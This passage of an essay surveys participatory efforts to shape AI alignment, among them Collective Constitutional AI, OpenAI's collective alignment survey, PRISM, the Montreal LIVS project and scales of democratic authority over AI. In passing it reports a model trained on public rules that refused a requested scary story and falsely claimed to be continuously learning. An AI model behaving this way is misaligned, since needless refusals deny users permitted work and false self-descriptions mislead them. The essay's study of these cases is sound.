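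*AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science* by Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, argued that technical experts should not decide alone which risks count or whose values a safe system should follow. Lazar then helped organise the Stanford workshop, which brought safety and fairness researchers together for two days that November. The computer scientist Mark Riedl proposed aligning systems with a community's norms, and the audience asked which members would decide those norms. Marie-Therese Png of Oxford wanted affected communities, especially in poorer countries, to help define what counts as a risk. In the discussion that followed, participants said that some people should have a say about a technology before they have access to it. Value sensitive design would call them indirect stakeholders. Participants also noted that work on AI safety tended to leave out community advocacy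 groups.

The research agenda by Curtis and colleagues grew mainly out of discussions at another 2023 workshop, held by a Berkeley centre for alignment research. Its 14 authors include staff of the Future of Life Institute and of a foundation that promotes democratic control of AI. They recommend work on preference aggregation, which they say draws on participatory design among other fields, and cite WeBuildAI as a precedent. They also want public deliberation to have "real power and control" over decisions about AI. But they left out proposals that didn't involve new research, such as creating public institutions or changing how companies are structured, even though those changes are the most likely to give anyone that power.

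The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which was active in 2025 and 2026, is the clearest example of a lasting joint body. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite it as a sign that people are already working to connect the communities. But they describe parallel conference tracks with no contact between them as typical of compartmentalised coexistence, and the association's separate tracks could end up that way.

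A small group of people did much of this work. Jacqueline Harding co-wrote the report on the Stanford workshop, and she wrote *What Is AI Safety?* with Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini. Kirk-Giannini also worked on the research agenda, as did Luke Thorburn, who co-wrote *Views on AI Aren't Binary*.

### Which explanations fit the evidence

Separate institutions are the best-supported explanation. They can keep two communities from engaging with each other without anyone intending it, and complaints from language-processing researchers suggest that this happened even where the communities shared a subject and weren't fighting about politics. The workshops also support this explanation, because researchers from both fields found plenty to discuss once invited. This evidence is weaker, though, because people who accept such invitations are more open-minded than most.

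The communities worked on different problems, which explains why their institutions initially grew apart. Christiano's reasons for defining alignment narrowly were sincere and, in 2018, sensible, but they justified the lack of engagement less well as alignment methods went into products. The difference in methods also helps explain why there was little engagement with value sensitive design and participatory design, whose interviews and mock-ups were harder to use than a fairness formula.

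Differences in priorities and politics explain the quarrels between the two fields much better than they explain why the fields engaged so little. Most researchers in both fields never joined the quarrels, and a designer who had spent ten years working with nurses may not have known about them.

These explanations are inferences from what researchers published and what a few said in interviews. A direct test would be to ask a few hundred alignment researchers whether they had heard of participatory design and, if so, why they didn't use it. If most had never heard of it, institutions would be the most likely cause. If most knew it well but thought it useless for training models, the difference in method would matter more than it now seems to.

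## Public input to language models

Two months after the 2023 pause letter, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would test democratic ways of deciding how AI systems should behave. OpenAI did not promise to follow the results. That year the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, also started its Alignment Assemblies. *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* describes them as a way to work out how input from society could shape AI development.

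The Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting rules. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues wrote that they believed it was the first language model fine-tuned on rules collected from the public.

### How the vote worked

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools did not allow matching by race. People qualified only if they had recently talked about generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. In pilots without this screen, participants had submitted confused or irrelevant statements.

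Huang and colleagues assumed the screen would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the other 42% had not, and having heard of it was not enough to pass the screen. The sample therefore represented Americans who were already following AI. It would have excluded a patient who first came across a chatbot when her hospital used one to summarise her record.

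Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing rules. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything that training could not achieve, which left 275 statements. The removed statements included one that the AI should report illegal activity and another, mentioned in Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), that people with criminal records should not be allowed to use AI. Participants could therefore influence how the chatbot talked, but not who could use it or for what purpose.

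To choose among the 275, the organisers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into groups by how they vote, and here it found two. For each statement s, the measure multiplies together the share of each group g that agrees:

GAC(s) = Π_g P(agree | g, s).

A statement scores 1 if everybody agrees and 0 if nobody in one of the groups agrees. The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They chose that number mainly to reduce the risk of the training failing and to make the two constitutions comparable. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, so a statement that was equally popular in both groups needed just over 85% support.

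*Alignment as Jurisprudence (2026)* objects that this process involves a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly fair, because either group can block a rule that a large majority wants. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and a statement has 95% support in the larger group and 70% in the smaller. About 87% of all participants agree with the statement, but it scores 0.665 and fails.

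However, this protects a minority only if Polis identifies it as a group. If 14% of each group reject a statement, it scores 0.74 and passes. People with a psychiatric history would probably be spread across both groups, so they could easily make up that 14%.

The measure also excludes disputed statements without resolving the disagreement. The statement that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences missed the cut-off, and so did the statement that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Most of the rules that reached the cut-off were ones few people would oppose, such as being respectful.

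Huang and colleagues found little polarisation overall and took this as a sign that the public has common ground on AI. Vague wording could explain some of this agreement. They acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

### From three statements to a commercial model

The public's statements included three about disability: that AI should be "adaptable, accessible and flexible" to people with disabilities, that it should be accessible to them, and that it should be understanding of them. The researchers merged the three so that the idea would not count three times. They then turned the merged statement into an instruction to prefer the answer that is most understanding of disabled people and easiest for them to use and adapt, which became the fourteenth of 75 principles in the public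 constitution.

Constitutional AI, Anthropic's variation on RLHF, trains a model to follow written principles by using a second model, the grader, in place of human raters. The grader is given a principle and two answers to a prompt, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. For example, if a patient asked how to get to the eye clinic, the disability principle might lead the grader to pick an answer that mentions the lift.

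A principle has little effect if few of the prompts involve its subject. Anthropic used the same prompts for the public constitution as for its own, and later called this "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts.

*The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that Anthropic added a version of the experiment's disability principle to the constitution for Claude 3, the commercial models it released that March. Most of the other principles were the ones Anthropic had published in May 2023. This is the clearest case of members of the public changing a product that many people used, but it was one principle out of 75, and Anthropic chose which one.

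### Comparing the two models

Anthropic tested the public constitution by training two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The "public" model used the 75 principles from the vote, and the "standard" model used Anthropic's own 58. Both were the size of Claude Instant, one of the company's cheaper models in 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
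|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU test) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K test) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The Elo scores come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the answers they preferred. With a gap of 22 points, the standard model would win about 53% of comparisons on harmlessness. Huang and colleagues describe this gap as only just statistically significant, whereas Anthropic had reported no significant difference in its announcement the year before. The public's rules did not make the model noticeably less capable or less helpful.

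The public model was less biased than the standard model on all nine dimensions tested in BBQ, a test of social bias that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The improvement was comparatively large for disability. The disability principle may explain this, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of one rule because the two constitutions differed in dozens of ways and Anthropic trained only one model on each. Anthropic later reported that adding the principle to Claude 3's constitution reduced stereotype bias, which is closer to a test of the principle itself.

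On questions from opinion surveys, the model trained on the public's rules gave answers that were two to three percentage points less like Americans' answers than the standard model's. This was true across the political spectrum, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model more often declined to give opinions, as one would expect from a constitution that stressed impartiality. Participants seem to have wanted a chatbot that didn't share opinions, so an opinion survey is a poor test of whether the model met their wishes.

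Some of the rules had effects that the voters may not have expected. One principle favoured the response that is "least scary", and the public model refused to tell a scary story about death when a user asked for one. Another favoured responses that indicate learning from mistakes. When someone asked the public model whether it could learn new things, it falsely replied that it was continuously learning and became smarter with more data, even though its constitution asked for truthfulness several times. The standard model explained that its knowledge was fixed by its training.

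The participants voted on rules without seeing how a model might apply them, and Huang and colleagues suggest showing people examples in future. Huang and colleagues also had no direct way to measure whether the model followed its constitution. According to *C3AI (2025)*, researchers had still not investigated how closely a model trained this way follows each principle.

### What the voters left out

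About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and its rules more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

Anthropic's constitution contained four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. The public constitution calls for the AI to accept people of all races and religions but does not mention non-Western people, although one of the organisers' starting statements included respect for their perspectives. An American chatbot can affect these people, but only those living in the United States were eligible to vote. A representative sample of one country can therefore weaken protections for people outside it.

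The two lists also differ on the alignment community's main worries. The last 15 of Anthropic's 58 principles are mostly about threats to humanity and the AI's own desires, identity or power. Only a few of the public's 75 cover these topics, including one that prefers the response with "the least jealousy towards humans". The count exaggerates the difference, because Anthropic's list contains repeats, while the organisers merged the public's duplicates. Participants had backed several statements that AI should not rule people. But they showed little interest in details such as self-replication, which people who don't work on AI are unlikely to think of unprompted.

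Collective Constitutional AI draws on participatory machine learning, the youngest of the participatory traditions. Huang and colleagues presented it at FAccT, and they cite both *Power to the People?* and the review of 80 projects by Delgado and colleagues. They also use voting theory and theories of public deliberation. They cite neither Friedman's work on value sensitive design nor the Scandinavian union projects.

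### Small groups and individual ratings

Two other projects from 2024 looked more closely at whose views a model should reflect. In STELA, Bergman and colleagues held discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States instead of surveying the whole population. Participants discussed examples of what a language model might write, and the researchers used their comments to draw up rules for such models. These rules differed from the ones developers had written.

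Unlike Polis, discussion let participants explain their objections. It also allowed a small community's concerns to be recorded without first winning support from everyone else. However, a few focus groups can't show how common a view is, even within the community they come from. STELA also produced rules rather than a trained model, so it can't show how the rules would affect a chatbot's answers.

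STELA has an unusually direct link to the participatory traditions, because three of its six authors, Iason Gabriel, William Isaac and Shakir Mohamed, had already co-written *Power to the People?* with Birhane.

PRISM, a dataset by Kirk and colleagues, links each rating of a language model's answer to a profile of the rater. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model is trained on raters' choices without any record of who made them. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries about their backgrounds and what they wanted from AI. The same people then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, often on controversial subjects, and rated the answers.

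With data like this, the hospital's supplier could check whether patients and clinicians preferred different summaries before averaging their choices. It could also train the assistant on choices from a different mix of people and see how the assistant changed. Kirk and colleagues included samples that matched the British and American populations, and they argued that developers need to consider carefully who gives which feedback.

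PRISM widened participation in feedback, but its participants did not write or approve any rules. A company can use the dataset to identify a neglected minority or to fit the average preference more closely, and the participants have no say in that choice. The 21 models are now out of date, but the method of linking ratings to people is still current.

### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's counterpart to a constitution is the Model Spec, a document that defines how the company wants its models to behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), OpenAI said it was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people, who reviewed the models' behaviour and proposed rules.

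OpenAI published results in August 2025. According to its *Collective alignment* (2025), the participants lived in 19 countries, and about a third were in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec. Each person received between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, with four possible answers to each. They ranked the answers, explained their rankings, and wrote their own criteria for judging the answers.

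This avoids one of the problems with Collective Constitutional AI. Someone who sees an actual refusal to tell a scary story can object to it, whereas someone voting on whether a chatbot should be scary has to imagine the consequences. But OpenAI chose the prompts, so participants could not raise a subject that the company had overlooked.

OpenAI compared the participants' views with its rules, the Model Spec, by having GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to those rules. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time on average. Guessing would have scored 50% if OpenAI measured agreement on pairs of answers. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

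The 80% agreement is weaker evidence of public support for the Model Spec than it looks. GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from data on human preferences, as OpenAI points out, so it may have agreed with participants for reasons unrelated to the document. The Model Spec is also vague enough in places that another model could have read it differently.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In the first, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes, and kept those that brought the rankings based on the Model Spec closer to the participants' rankings. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. From one conversation, the researcher noticed that people would want the chatbot to take account of indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference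 the automated method had missed. However, a researcher could not read the responses of a million people this way.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. In some disagreements, participants wanted something that the Model Spec already intended but worded unclearly, so OpenAI could clarify the text without changing its policy. OpenAI was less likely to accept proposals that contradicted an existing principle, and least likely to accept changes to the document's highest-ranking rules.

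OpenAI was cautious mainly about political and sexual content, and did not loosen its rules in either area at that stage. Participants had judged political answers one at a time, without considering that a more permissive rule might let someone target persuasion at individuals on a huge scale. They had also judged erotica without weighing children's safety or people's emotional reliance on a chatbot.

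These concerns are reasonable, and a survey about single answers is a bad way to investigate them. But OpenAI could have raised these concerns with the participants and asked whether they changed their minds. It didn't show the participants the final proposals either, and it acknowledges that it may have misinterpreted what they meant.

OpenAI's account doesn't discuss earlier participatory research, but one of its four core contributors, Mitchell Gordon, appears to be the lead author of *Jury Learning*, a 2022 CHI paper about including dissenting voices in machine learning models. Huang and colleagues had cited that paper as an example of participation in AI.

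### The rules since then

There is less public evidence of what the laboratories have done with these methods since. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in collective alignment and similar ways of collecting public feedback, but this is a commitment to the approach rather than a new result.

Anthropic changed the kind of document that a public vote would feed into. The 2023 constitution was a list of short principles, so adding the public's rule about disability was simple. The January 2026 version tries to explain to Claude why Anthropic wants it to behave in certain ways. According to *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following*, the company believes models need this understanding to apply broad principles in unfamiliar situations.

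A long document that explains its reasoning may well work better than a list of rules, given how the rule about scariness affected the public model. It also makes public input harder to organise. People can vote on a sentence in a few seconds, but a long argument about how to weigh honesty against kindness takes time to read, and changing one paragraph may affect the rest. A citizens' panel that met for several weekends would suit such a document better than a Polis vote. Fortune reports that Anthropic expects its document to evolve, so there will be opportunities to involve the public.

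### Diaries of misalignment

Two studies from 2026 used participatory design methods more directly, with far fewer people. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) argue that people often discover what they value only when an AI system does something that feels wrong. They therefore wanted users to be able to influence a model while using it, not just supply data for its training.

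The researchers recruited 12 people through their academic networks, in fields from engineering to the humanities. All of them considered language models in the role of research assistant, though some were new to using models that way. For two weeks, participants kept a diary of moments when a model's response didn't fit the situation. They then met in four workshops of about three hours each to discuss what had been at stake in those moments and imagine better ways of handling them.

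Few of the entries resembled the ethical dilemmas in alignment papers. Many participants complained of invented sources or wrong answers. One had asked for publications on movements against slavery and received mostly American material. Another, who was planning a study, asked how to handle participants' distress. The chatbot suggested that excluding people in a mental health crisis would conflict with the study's approach. Those people would have been indirect stakeholders, since they had no part in the conversation, and they were protected only because the researcher recognised the advice as bad.

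Participants usually responded by rewriting their prompts, but some had no interest in learning to do this well. In the workshops they proposed alternatives, including a world map showing which places an answer drew on, sliders for balancing competing values, and a daily limit on use. Several groups also wanted the option of not using the model at all. The Korean Christians in the prayer study had reached a similar conclusion about a different use of AI.

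Nobody built these tools, and the study did not change any model, but Arzberger and colleagues argue that the technology to build them already exists. A slider could, for example, add an instruction to the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity, or select among several draft answers. They also warn that controls with no real effect on the model would be "performative".

Arzberger and colleagues' approach gives users more to do, even if the controls work. A busy doctor won't spend the afternoon adjusting sliders, and the patient whose record she is summarising has none to adjust. They address the extra work by making participation optional and leaving developers responsible for the system. But the patient still has no say, because their method only involves the person using the model.

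The study draws on both design traditions, citing Friedman and colleagues on value sensitive design as well as Birhane and Delgado. Its workshop exercises come from design research. Íñigo de Troya, one of its authors, also led the study of the Dutch city's algorithm register.

### Editors and their encyclopedia

In *Editorial Alignment*, Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026) worked with a Nordic online encyclopedia that was developing a chatbot to answer questions using its articles. Editors normally check an article before it appears, but they can't do the same for answers the chatbot writes on demand. The researchers wanted to turn the editors' standards into rules the chatbot could follow on its own.

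Four senior editors attended each of two workshops, in late 2025 and spring 2026, and three editors attended both. At the first workshop, they agreed that the chatbot had to be reliable and that its tone was too formal for young readers, but they couldn't say precisely what the tone should be. Enni and colleagues thought this was because much of an editor's knowledge is tacit, meaning editors can use it without being able to put it into words.

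For the second workshop, the researchers therefore had each editor choose three of 20 real exchanges with a prototype and correct them in advance. In one exchange, a user had asked about train departures, and the chatbot's reply described the history and geography of the stations before stating that it was the wrong place to ask. Another answer, about a form of neurodivergence, was accurate but left out context that would have countered a common prejudice. The group discussed the corrections and drew up a list of rules as they went.

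The researchers then used a language model to help them write four answers deliberately in the wrong style, and showed these to the editors. One told a story, and another imitated social media and used emojis. The editors had no complaint about the amount of information, but they strongly disliked the tone. They objected to anything that addressed readers directly or made assumptions about them. One said that an editor who tries "to crawl into the reader's head" is on shaky ground. Nobody had stated this rule before, although tone had come up at both workshops.

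The result was a standard with five values, such as respecting the reader's time and not talking down to them, and twelve rules. Under the rules, the chatbot should begin with a summary, define essential concepts, and avoid figurative language and emotional judgements. The developers implemented the most important rules without retraining the model, through the instructions and context they gave it and limits on the form of its answers. The chatbot stopped sounding like a conversation partner and began to write in the third person, with a short summary followed by the details.

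Participants' input changed the system's behavior more directly and visibly in this project than in the others. The project also shows why examples matter, since seeing bad answers led participants to a rule that discussing tone had not. But Enni and colleagues didn't measure how consistently the chatbot followed the standard, or whether readers understood its new answers better. The editors accepted that a formal style might lose some readers. The encyclopedia's managers cared more about reaching young and less educated people, none of whom took part.

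Enni and colleagues place their work in the Scandinavian tradition and cite Ehn and Bødker. They compare the editors to the newspaper typesetters in that tradition's early projects, whose skills and jobs were also at risk from new technology. They acknowledge that their project, like those earlier ones, leaves out readers and other affected people.

They criticize attempts to make alignment democratic by "sourcing" values from part of a population and combining them mathematically, and cite Collective Constitutional AI as an example. The criticism is fair in that the 1,002 Americans never discussed their rules with each other or saw the result before training. But four editors who share a profession and an employer can agree in one workshop, which 1,002 strangers probably can't. The editors' method suits an institution that already has standards, while a general-purpose chatbot has no equivalent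 group whose judgement everyone else accepts.

Enni and colleagues apply the same criticism to themselves. The encyclopedia's management owns the chatbot project and can override the standard without asking the editors.

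## Influence over outputs and authority over decisions

The encyclopedia's editors had influence over a chatbot's answers but no final authority over them. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes this difference as one between outcome pluralism and procedural pluralism. Outcome pluralism means that a system's outputs reflect many views. The system can offer several reasonable answers, let users steer it towards a perspective, or match the spread of opinion in a population. Procedural pluralism means that affected people share authority over the decisions behind the outputs, such as how to define the problem, which categories to use, how to combine judgements and when to revise the system. People have procedural standing if they can influence, contest, revise, veto or appeal these decisions, rather than only supply data.

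A system can have plural outputs without shared authority over decisions, or the reverse. For example, a hospital's AI assistant might write one summary that includes old psychiatric diagnoses and one that omits them, even though the hospital chose both formats alone and could drop either at any time. If a patients' council had the power to rewrite the rules, it might still choose a single format for everybody.

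Mushkani worries most about categories. If the assistant files six sessions of grief counselling under "psychiatric history", a patient who can only choose whether to show that history has no way to object that grief isn't an illness. Mushkani calls this ontological flattening, in which the system turns a disputed idea into a fixed category, loses the disagreement, and gives affected people no real way to challenge it. All software simplifies, and Mushkani accepts this if the builders limit the system's scope, explain their choices, keep a record of dissent and let people appeal.

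### Public spaces in Montreal

The clearest example is an earlier paper of Mushkani's own, *LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), which describes a two-year project to train an image generator on Montreal residents' ideas of a good public space. The team contacted 100 community organisations, and 30 took part, including a Congolese community centre and an LGBTQ+ centre. In six workshops, 28 people compared photographs of real places and came up with 634 concepts, such as lighting, seating and signs in several languages. The team merged these into 35 criteria, which participants ranked and refined into six: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

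Eighteen participants then compared pairs of generated images. For each pair, they used sliders to show which image was better on up to three of the six criteria, because pilot participants had found six too many to judge at once. The finished dataset has 37,710 comparisons of 13,462 images.

The team trained the generator with Direct Preference Optimization, a relative of RLHF that learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, without a separate reward model. This method needs one winner per pair, so the researchers picked the image that was preferred on more criteria. Suppose a participant prefers the left image for safety and comfort because it has bright lamps and plenty of benches, but prefers the right one for inclusivity because it has signs in several languages. The left image wins two to one, and the generator is trained to treat it as better overall. The preference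 for the signs is lost, even if the participant cared far more about them than about the benches. The training also ignored neutral answers.

When residents compared the retrained generator with the original, they preferred the new one about 700 times and the old one about 300 times, and were neutral about 1,100 times. The new images had clearer walkways and better seating. Residents had also asked for ramps, tactile paving and multilingual signs under accessibility and inclusivity, but these didn't appear consistently. Majority voting may have caused this, but the original generator may also have been bad at drawing such details, and inclusivity had received the fewest ratings.

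The neutral answers are hard to interpret. The two images may look alike, one may be safer and the other more welcoming, or the quality may not show in a picture, such as whether the people in a square would accept a newcomer. In *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis that includes the project, Mushkani (2026) treats these answers as a "governance signal", a reason for people to discuss the question instead of forcing it into the training.

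The researchers could have kept a separate preference for each criterion, or trained the model to reproduce the neutral answers too. Either change might have preserved more of what residents thought, but neither would have given them a say in the training rule. Residents helped write the criteria and the image descriptions, and they judged the results. Mushkani records residents' longer-term authority over publication, revision and use as partial or unknown.

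Mushkani proposes an audit that distinguishes several degrees of authority. Co-design ranks above consultation and lets people influence categories or working methods. Delegated authority lets them make a defined decision, and a veto or pause lets them stop a release under stated conditions. A right of appeal requires a named person to answer their objections, and binding review means nothing proceeds until the review is complete. The Montreal residents had co-design, at least over the criteria. The audit draws on 11 expert interviews and three of Mushkani's own projects, and nobody has tested whether it improves any decision.

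### A model with no single community

Like most participatory AI projects, the Montreal project concerned one use in one city. Large language models are foundation models, which companies train on enormous amounts of data so that they or others can adapt them to many tasks. The model underlying the hospital's assistant might also mark essays in Lagos and write advertisements in Lyon, so no single community can speak for everyone it affects. Most communities also couldn't afford to train their own model, which can cost more than a billion dollars.

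In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) used the four dimensions from the review by Delgado and colleagues to examine attempts to involve outsiders in foundation models. They rated ordinary RLHF as consultation on every dimension. Projects that collect public rules, such as Collective Constitutional AI, rated higher on why they involved people and whom they involved, but not on what participants could change. Red teaming, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave, allowed more discussion, but the developer still decided what to do about the findings.

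Suresh and colleagues call this limit the participatory ceiling. They attribute it partly to central control, because a company that owns a model has little incentive to share decisions about it, and partly to the attempt to make one model suit everyone. A teacher can say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom, but she can use little of that knowledge if a developer asks her whether being respectful should matter more in a model than conveying clear intentions. Publishing the model for anyone to download would not remove the ceiling, because a central group still has to organise its development, and few institutions can afford to run it at scale.

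### Building on top of the model

Suresh and colleagues suggest adding a layer, called the subfloor, between the foundation model and the surface layer of individual uses. The subfloor would contain data, adapted models, audits and rules for one field, such as medicine, and a union, charity or local government could own it.

One of their examples resembles the hospital's assistant. Software that transcribes and summarises appointments has to work for many accents, but a single clinic may have few recordings of some of them. Patient groups could pool recordings from their communities, adapt a shared speech model, and check it for the risks that worry them most. Black midwives, for instance, might help decide which errors in maternity care to look for. Each clinic and its patients would then decide whether to use the tool.

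A subfloor could also pressure the foundation model's developer. A journalist who objects to her articles being used as training data has little leverage alone, but a media union could demand their removal or negotiate a licence for all its members. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, quotes a more ambitious proposal for language models "owned and led by journalists".

The examples are hypothetical, and Suresh and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Responsibility for harm becomes harder to trace when three organisations shape a system. A subfloor that covered something as broad as the English language could become another central power. Marginalised people might also have to do much of the unpaid work. An adapted model inherits biases from the model beneath it, and the patient groups can detect these biases but may be unable to remove them.

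Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, reach a similar view from the Scandinavian tradition. The co-authors include Susanne Bødker, who worked on the UTOPIA project for newspaper workers. They concede that no community process can realistically overcome the cost and scale of training a foundation model, so they concentrate on systems built on one. For these systems, people who know the work can still choose training data, judge outputs and decide how much to automate.

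In one case, school classes label the sentiment of sentences from Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales. Labels from several classes go into a larger model, which those classes can then use. In another, researchers built a tool that highlights places where a Wikipedia article might need a link, and left every edit to volunteer editors.

The industrial cases gave people less control. At LEGO, quality inspectors rejected augmented-reality glasses and helped design a display set into a table, but the researchers alone chose the AI methods. A weather-forecasting start-up put a farmer on its advisory board and redrew its maps after farmers found them unfamiliar. The farmers decide where to put the weather stations, but the start-up owns the stations and their data. The start-up also found participation hard to combine with the pressure to get a product to market. Working above the foundation model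 makes participation more practical, but participants may still influence only the interface.

### A model made of contributions

Researchers could assemble a foundation model from parts that different people contribute, rather than work around an existing one. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* tested this idea by asking 236 researchers to submit language models they had trained. The project received 61 models and tried 14 ways of combining up to 32 of them. Some methods sent each question to the most suitable model, some had models revise one another's answers, and others merged the models' parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

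The best combinations scored up to 15% higher than conventional models across 15 tests. They also beat a model with more than twice as many parameters as all 32 contributions combined. The advantage was larger on tests about cultures and values. Diversity itself seemed to help. Groups of eight varied models did about 14% better on average than groups of eight similar ones. But most of the conventional models were open models from 2024, so the results don't show that the method could match the best models of 2026.

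Contributors also benefited from the combined system. Thirty independent judges compared its answers with those of contributors' own models on the kinds of tasks the contributors cared about. The judges preferred the combined system 71% of the time and the individual model 11% of the time, and the rest were ties.

Opening a system to contributors also lets in hostile ones. When two of eight models were malicious, the accuracy of one method that picked a single model for each question fell by up to 73%, because it kept picking a malicious one. Methods that combined all the models' contributions lost much less accuracy.

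These results mainly concern outcome pluralism because, as the researchers acknowledge, they kept control of the systems. A contributor can refuse to take part, set conditions or withdraw a model, which is more power than an RLHF rater has. But withdrawing doesn't let her decide what the remaining system does. If the researchers have merged her model's parameters with the others, somebody also has to rebuild the system without hers. The contributors were all academics who could train a language model, which few hospital patients can do.

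### From advice to binding decisions

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a scale for how much power an organisation has given to a democratic process. The scale is based on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, in which control passes gradually from driver to car.

| Level | What the democratic process does | What the organisation keeps |
|---|---|---|
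| 0 | Nothing | Every decision |
| 1 | Gives advice | The choice of question, and freedom to interpret the answer |
| 2 | Writes a decision that is ready to use | A right to amend or veto it under rules set in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision, if it is feasible and within the agreed scope | The choice of when to hold a process |
| 4 | Starts automatically when a set condition arises, such as the planned release of a model, and makes a binding decision | Control over the conditions and the procedure |
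| 5 | Also decides when and how to use democratic processes | No final say in that area |

Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI at level 1. It could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would merge, reword, and accept or reject the public's rules, and level 3 if Anthropic had also promised to adopt the result. OpenAI's 2025 survey would be at level 1 too, since the company chose which proposals to accept.

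Like Arnstein's ladder, this scale ranks control, but it also considers who can start a process. A company that makes binding promises but alone decides when to consult people can avoid every awkward subject. An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content moderation, is at level 4 for individual posts, where its rulings bind the company, but at level 1 for general policy. A laboratory could similarly let the public control a chatbot's tone and nothing else. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective input should extend beyond data to a system's infrastructure, objectives and design.

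A high level on the scale doesn't guarantee a good process. For example, Meta did not design the Oversight Board to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess separately whether participants are representative and informed, whether the organisation can bind itself, and whether the public trusts the result. They warn that moving up the scale too soon could commit an organisation to a badly made decision.

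Giving the public binding power is also different from giving the people affected a right to challenge decisions. A representative panel could vote at level 3 to put old psychiatric diagnoses in every summary. Patients with those diagnoses would then be worse off than if the hospital had asked for advice and ignored it, and they would still need a way to appeal. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that democratic legitimacy also depends on people being able to withdraw consent, and that the public should be able to raise problems collectively once a system is in use. Forty patients who each reported the same kind of disclosure would have a stronger case than one patient whose complaint looked like an isolated mistake.

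### Why developers keep the final say

Developers have reasons for staying near the bottom of the scale, some of them good, and the most obvious is speed. Ovadya and colleagues describe a hypothetical citizens' assembly of 100 people who spend 60 hours deliberating on AI persuasion. A company that discovers its chatbot is giving out instructions for making a poison can't wait that long. Ovadya and colleagues count emergencies as a reason for a lower level, but point out that organisations can prepare faster procedures in advance. Most decisions about a chatbot's general rules aren't emergencies.

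Secrecy is harder to deal with because people who decide whether to release a model need to know how it fails, but those details may be commercially valuable or useful to an attacker. A small panel could examine confidential evidence, but everyone else would have to trust its account. *Going public* (2023), an interview study of commercial AI laboratories, found that staff could be reluctant to share identifiable details even with researchers. It also found confusion about which team was responsible for public participation, so some laboratories may have had no one with the authority to promise outsiders a say.

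Companies can have reasons not to share power whether or not they are legally liable. Suresh and colleagues argue that companies have less reason to work with affected communities when they aren't liable for what customers do with their models. Working with advocacy groups also exposes a company to criticism and regulation. But a company that is liable may want to keep a veto, because an injured patient would probably sue the company rather than the citizens who voted for the rule. Level 3 partly allows for this by exempting decisions that are legally or technically impossible, but it doesn't settle who pays when a lawful decision turns out badly.

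The most serious objection is that a binding public vote could make a system less safe. Patients might vote to remove psychiatric drugs from every summary, and an emergency doctor could then prescribe something that reacts with one of them. If the vote in Collective Constitutional AI had been binding on a commercial model, it could have removed some of Anthropic's protections against an AI seeking power, a subject participants had shown little interest in.

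Ovadya and colleagues reply that ordinary people shouldn't make purely technical decisions, but that many choices about AI depend on values. They also say that citizens' assemblies have handled similarly complex subjects with expert help. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia, adds that developers' own incentives often conflict with safety and that outsiders notice failures developers miss. This is a strong argument for listening to outsiders and for independent checks on companies, but a weaker one for letting a vote overrule a safety test.

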